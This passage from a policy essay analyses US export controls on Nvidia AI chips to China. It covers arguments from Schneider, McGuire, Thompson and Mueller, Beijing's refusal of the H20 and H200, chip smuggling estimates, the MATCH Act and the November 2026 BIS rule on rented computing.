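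Huawei has improved its chips faster than McGuire expected. He thought Huawei would take until the end of 2027 to match the H100. In September 2026, Huawei said its Ascend 960DT would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). That is three quarters ahead of schedule, but Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The shortage supports McGuire's view that Nvidia's sales would mostly have added to China's supply.

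### Taiwan and the risk of war

The technology analyst Ben Thompson had a different reason for selling. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in February 2025, he argued that the United States would be safer if China depended on Taiwan's chips as much as America does. TSMC's factories are within range of Chinese missiles, so China could destroy them without invading. If the United States alone had AI powerful enough for an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy the factories. Thompson therefore wanted China to rely on both American chips and TSMC. He restated the argument in Stratechery in January 2026.

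Schneider accepted that this might matter "on the margin". But he thought chips would be about the twelfth thing on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding whether to go to war, after politics in Beijing and Taipei, the army's competence and corruption, and the willingness of the United States and Japan to fight. He accused technology analysts of "technological myopia". Thompson had complained that American commentators treated China as a prop, and Schneider made the same complaint about Thompson. He found it bizarre to assume that invasion was China's only way out, since China has often worked its way up under difficult conditions, as DeepSeek's engineers did.

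Miller added that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China are for phones and computers, so China would depend on TSMC even if it stopped buying Nvidia chips. He also noted that SMIC was still using much of its best capacity for smartphones, which would be an odd choice if China's leaders believed AI would decide the future.

Schneider's answer works well against the idea that China would invade because it was missing out on AI, but less well against Thompson's warning about a decisive American military lead. If AI did give one side such a lead, chips would rank much higher than twelfth, and Schneider himself argues that computing power will shape national strength for decades. He did say it was an open question how far AI would change the military balance. He also suggested that a large American lead could prevent a war because Beijing would see no chance of winning, while Thompson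 expects the same lead to provoke an attack. Neither has direct evidence of how Beijing would react.

### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia could also argue that sales in China pay for the research that keeps it ahead. Schneider answered, much as he had in April, that a company worth $4 trillion would be "just fine" without another $10 billion of sales. He accepted that the argument was stronger for other companies. He said Intel got 35 percent of its revenue from China, and some chip equipment makers had got 30 to 40 percent in some years.

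The figures mostly support him. China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the ban. AMD was more exposed, getting 24 percent of its 2024 revenue from China.

### Beijing's refusal

Chinese officials began to criticise the H20 soon after Washington agreed to sell it. China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign chips. The internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over claims that the chips contained a "kill switch" to disable them remotely. On 9 August state television reported on possible hidden access to the chips, citing a study by Tim Fist, who had co-written with Schneider in 2023. State media also complained that the H20 used too much electricity. It performs 0.37 trillion operations per second for each watt, below an official target of 0.5. Heim said this made it inefficient for training, but far more efficient than any Huawei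 chip for inference.

Miller offered several explanations that could all be true. The security services might really be afraid, especially since Congress was debating a bill to require location tracking in exported chips. Huawei's allies might want to protect its market. Beijing might also be pressuring Nvidia to lobby Washington for more.

Schneider thought Chinese ministries disagreed among themselves, much as American ones did, and that some of their fears were sincere. But he also thought China was bargaining. Nvidia had $10 to 15 billion of chips it was eager to ship, so this was a good moment to demand lower prices or extra security checks. If China appeared not to want the chips, selling them would also look like a smaller concession in Washington. He warned Americans not to take the statements at face value, saying, "It's not as if Alibaba's not going to buy these chips."

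Leicht notes that Beijing then went beyond warnings and banned Chinese purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip. McGuire still called the refusal of the H20 a "negotiating ploy" that autumn. He argued that China seemed to want Blackwell chips, which could contain a kill switch just as easily. His other explanation was that Chinese leaders had overestimated what Huawei could make because nobody wanted to give them bad news.

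Trump's approval of sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025 at first fitted the bargaining theory, but Beijing did not then open the market. It had already switched to promoting Chinese chips by the time Trump agreed, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. China may be holding out for Blackwell, but the simpler explanation now is that it is protecting Huawei. Schneider was probably right that Chinese companies wanted the chips, since Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia when they can get it, but he underestimated how far the government would go to stop them from buying.

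The refusal also weakens the case for selling. Washington cannot keep China dependent on chips that Beijing tells its companies not to buy. Leicht's fear that a ban would provoke China is also harder to sustain if China was willing to give up the same chips.

### Military use and the missing concession

Schneider's first argument against selling was that the Chinese state could use the chips. He said he "used to be more sanguine" about military use of commercial chips, but had changed his mind because AI was so useful to armies and the United States would have no control over a data centre inside China. He cited reports that engineers from Alibaba and ByteDance had helped Chinese intelligence sort through stolen US security-clearance files, and that part of the Chinese army had advertised for H20s. The Pentagon had just signed a $200 million contract with OpenAI, and he saw no reason to expect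 the Chinese army to be less interested in AI. Heim likewise said the army could use Tencent's chips over the internet without anyone outside knowing.

A single military project may need few chips, and China already had plenty, so the argument is strongest for uses that need a lot of inference. McGuire gave the example of thousands of drones that constantly query an AI model during a battle. He also expected AI to improve military logistics and hacking.

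Schneider also complained that the administration said it wanted to dominate AI, yet had approved the sales without getting any security concession from China. He suggested it could have asked Beijing to scrap some submarines or stop harassing the Philippines. Trump had described the export ban as a "restrictive covenant", a term from property law, and Schneider thought Trump had treated the matter like a real-estate deal. Fortune similarly wrote that the deal had turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip".

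Washington may have gotten something in return. Heim said some people had described the H20 as part of the trade talks with China, while others, including the Chinese side, denied it. He said he would accept the sales in exchange for a real security concession but not for 15 percent of the revenue, because "money doesn't help you."

Schneider wanted the government's 15 percent to at least serve the same purpose as the controls, and proposed spending it on drones for Taiwan or on helping BIS track down smuggled chips. On annual sales of $10 to 15 billion, the government's share would be $1.5 to 2.25 billion. A small part of that would have covered the random chip inspections that he, Fist and Heim proposed in 2023. But the money depended on Chinese companies buying the chips, and Beijing was already discouraging them from doing so.

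## H200 sales, chipmaking tools and rented computing

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, up from 15 percent in the August deal. The H200 is a standard Nvidia chip, unlike the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the 2023 rule's licensing threshold. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its total processing performance is 15,832. That is 6.7 times the H20's score and more than three times the threshold.

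### The H200 decision

On the morning of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Texas said they had intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Schneider opened an emergency episode of ChinaTalk by toasting the unlucky prosecutor. His guest, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, called Trump's decision "a disaster". He compared it to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and said US agencies could not get enough chips for their own work.

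Schneider saw a contradiction in Nvidia's message. Huang predicted that AI would transform every industry but played down its military value, which Schneider called "ludicrous". He also asked why China would want the chips inside its borders, since Chinese companies could already train models in Malaysia, which he thought was only "10%-annoying". He thought the best remaining reason was to do work too sensitive for a foreign data centre. Alperovitch agreed and expected China to give military and intelligence networks priority.

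Schneider thought hardly anyone but Nvidia would benefit from the sales. American cloud companies and AI developers would have to bid against Chinese buyers for a limited supply, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were backing the GAIN Act, a bill to give American customers priority. He cited an Institute for Progress chart that gave the United States and its allies about 13 times China's computing power. When supply is limited, each chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies, so moving one of the 13 units to China would cut the ratio from 13 to 1 to 12 to 2, or 6 to 1. Schneider said large sales would make it unclear who would lead in five to fifteen years, while Alperovitch said China would.

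Both men rejected the argument that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Alperovitch said Chinese companies could switch to Huawei in "days or weeks", though DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests otherwise. Schneider repeated his stronger argument from August, that Chinese companies could not rely on a supply that Trump might cut off. He added that Nvidia was selling only the bottom layer of American AI. Selling the whole "stack" would mean Amazon or Google running Western models on Nvidia's chips.

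Schneider joked that China's Ministry of State Security might block the purchases for fear of a CIA plot, but called this "a longshot". Beijing did hold its companies back from buying, though probably to protect Huawei, as Alperovitch had predicted. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case a year later. But Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero by then, so it can't have sold many.

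### Chips or tools

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang at length about selling to China. Schneider responded with a ChinaTalk essay, *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, asking whether AI chip exports were "a red herring". China's computing power depends on how many chips it can buy and how many it can make. Washington had argued about chip sales for more than a year while doing almost nothing about China's chip production, which depends on foreign chipmaking tools.

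The administration had raised the idea of controlling components for these tools in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, but Schneider saw no action afterwards. It had also issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended US blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. It wound that rule down after Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

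Schneider had complained about chipmaking tools in 2023 and again after the H20 ban. Now he called China's reliance on them "the single most important lever we have". He argued that only Nvidia and AMD gain from selling AI chips to China, and that in the West only the toolmakers gain from selling tools. He was surprised that more of the industry did not publicly support limits. One reason he gave was that companies feared Nvidia would punish critics by allocating them fewer chips, though Huang had told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia did not do this.

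His account of who gains from chip sales is most convincing while chips are scarce. But if Nvidia can sell all its chips outside China, even Nvidia gains little in the short run from selling to China. Alperovitch had suggested in December that Nvidia was interested in China because it needed new buyers, as its largest American customers were designing their own chips.

### The MATCH Act

Schneider looked to Congress to restrict chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act would replace controls on particular Chinese companies with controls on the whole country, so a toolmaker could no longer supply a Chinese factory just because that factory was not on a list. The bill would also restrict servicing of machines already in China, which Schneider had named in October 2023 as a gap in the controls. Factories need spare parts and maintenance, so this could reduce their current output as well as limit their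 expansion.

The bill also puts pressure on allies. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. MATCH would set a deadline, after which Washington would apply that rule to companies in countries that had not adopted similar controls. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of the Dutch company's sales were at risk.

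Schneider argued that a law would be less likely than a presidential decision to provoke China into restricting rare earths, because Trump could tell Xi Jinping that Congress had left him no choice. The fate of the Affiliates Rule partly supports this, since Beijing's pressure worked on an administration that was free to back down. But Trump can't use that excuse while he can still veto the bill, so Beijing has good reason to make threats until it becomes law. In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Even after a law passed, Beijing could put pressure on the Netherlands, or retaliate to discourage Congress from going further. A denunciation is much milder than a cut in rare earth exports, so nobody has yet tested Schneider's claim properly.

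MATCH had not become law by early December 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report of 4 December, still listed it as upcoming legislation. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for new chip restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If Congress passes that act but leaves out chipmaking tools, Schneider's complaint about the administration will apply to Congress too.

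### How much computing power is enough

Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on hacking by the Chinese army, arguing that the amount of computing power available for inference matters because a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that China had "plenty of compute already" and had passed any threshold needed for such hacking.

In his ChinaTalk essay Schneider answered with Jevons' paradox, which holds that people often use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. Demand for computing power was rising across the economy because more of it made people more productive, and he saw no reason for armies to be different. He added that researchers need computing power to develop better algorithms, so a shortage slows that work too. Huang had also said in another interview that China's military did not need Nvidia's chips. Schneider replied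 that, according to two CSET researchers, anyone could find the army's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware with a web search.

Huang's answer is reasonable for a task of fixed size, such as designing a single weapon, but much weaker for hacking, where more chips let an attacker probe more targets. Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026 that even with a model as good as America's, Chinese state hackers would have ten to a hundred times fewer chips to run it on.

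But Schneider's essay gives reasons to think this advantage is limited. He expected defenders to adapt to AI hacking by isolating their networks, so a lead in software would not last long. He also said armies would still need large numbers of physical weapons.

Chinese AI companies do seem to be short of chips. In Leong's (2026) interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Yang, a journalist at The Information, discussed why DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot have more money than they can spend on computing power.

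### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies were also getting chips that Washington had not licensed. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly a million H100s.

Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

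Trade figures rarely match, and these include ordinary servers that China can buy freely. But the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a server, which SemiAnalysis thinks only AI hardware can explain. SemiAnalysis estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. In 2023 Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the report, told Schneider that smugglers would not get billions of dollars' worth of chips into China every quarter. Spread over a full year, his firm's new estimate comes to about $2.75 billion a quarter.

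US officials suspected the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after the matter had become public. Huang had resigned earlier that month amid the controversy, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Blacklisting Megaspeed may not stop much of the trade, because a $7.5 billion gap in the chip figures, discussed in Yang's interview with Leong, points to other intermediaries.

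Renting was simpler than smuggling and mostly legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. BIS could have restricted this by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but had not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to expand the government's powers over such rentals, according to Asia Times.

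Chinese companies also bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries, which the October 2023 rule was supposed to prevent. The Commerce Department made this possible again in May 2025, when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, who thought Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips this way "very likely at scale". BIS issued guidance against the sales at the end of May 2026, but data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

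### The November 2026 rule

BIS directly addressed rented computing in a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get round limits on physical exports. It also said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests Commerce did not lead the policy.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 each. DeepSeek's version of the H800 had the same score as the H100, so the 2,048 chips it used to train V3 would have been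 2.7 times the limit.

BIS adds together the computing power of data centres only if they are linked to work as one, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Training a large model this way would be awkward, but inference would be much easier because each site could run its own copy of a finished model.

The rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for other customers can't simply start renting them to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

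Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

In 2025, Heim had suggested that the United States rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips, because Washington could cut off access later. Schneider had preferred Malaysian data centres for the same reason. The November rule does not prevent this approach, because BIS can license large rentals and smaller ones need no licence. But it is based on the view that renting is mainly a way to evade the controls.

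Rhodium Group modelled both approaches. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

| US policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
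|---|---|---|
| Rental through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement preserves a larger US lead in both cases, so renting would shrink that lead even if Washington can cut off access. But the lead under strict enforcement if China expands its own production is the same as the lead under renting if it doesn't. These projections depend on guesses about Chinese factories, but they still support Schneider's argument in April that Washington was neglecting chipmaking tools.

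### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, opposes the whole approach. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that restrictions on computing power cannot work unless they extend to ever more of the digital economy. He also thinks they help Beijing. China started a $47 billion fund for its chip industry in 2024 and has discouraged its companies from buying from Nvidia. Many of those companies would still prefer American chips, but blocking sales to them pushes them towards the domestic suppliers that Beijing wants them to use.

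Mueller considers AI a mostly civilian technology, not a weapon, and he says American companies lead because they compete in open markets. He compares the chip controls to the US limits on encryption exports in the 1990s, which the government abandoned under pressure from business and civil society. He also suspects a few large American companies support the current controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors.

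The history of the controls supports his first point. In 2022, BIS based its chip controls on two measurements. It has since added rules on chip density, foreign subsidiaries, high-bandwidth memory, rented computing and exports to five countries it is not targeting. Schneider and his guests would say that each addition closed a gap companies were using, but Mueller expects such a policy to grow in this way.

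His second point is less convincing. Beijing held its companies back from buying the H20 and the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell, so it seems determined to build its own industry whether or not the US sells chips. The comparison with encryption is also weak, because anyone can copy software, while China still cannot make enough advanced chips. Mueller's case is stronger for chip sales than for tools. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but Huawei still needs factories to make the chips. A ban on tools would limit those factories directly, though it would also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market.
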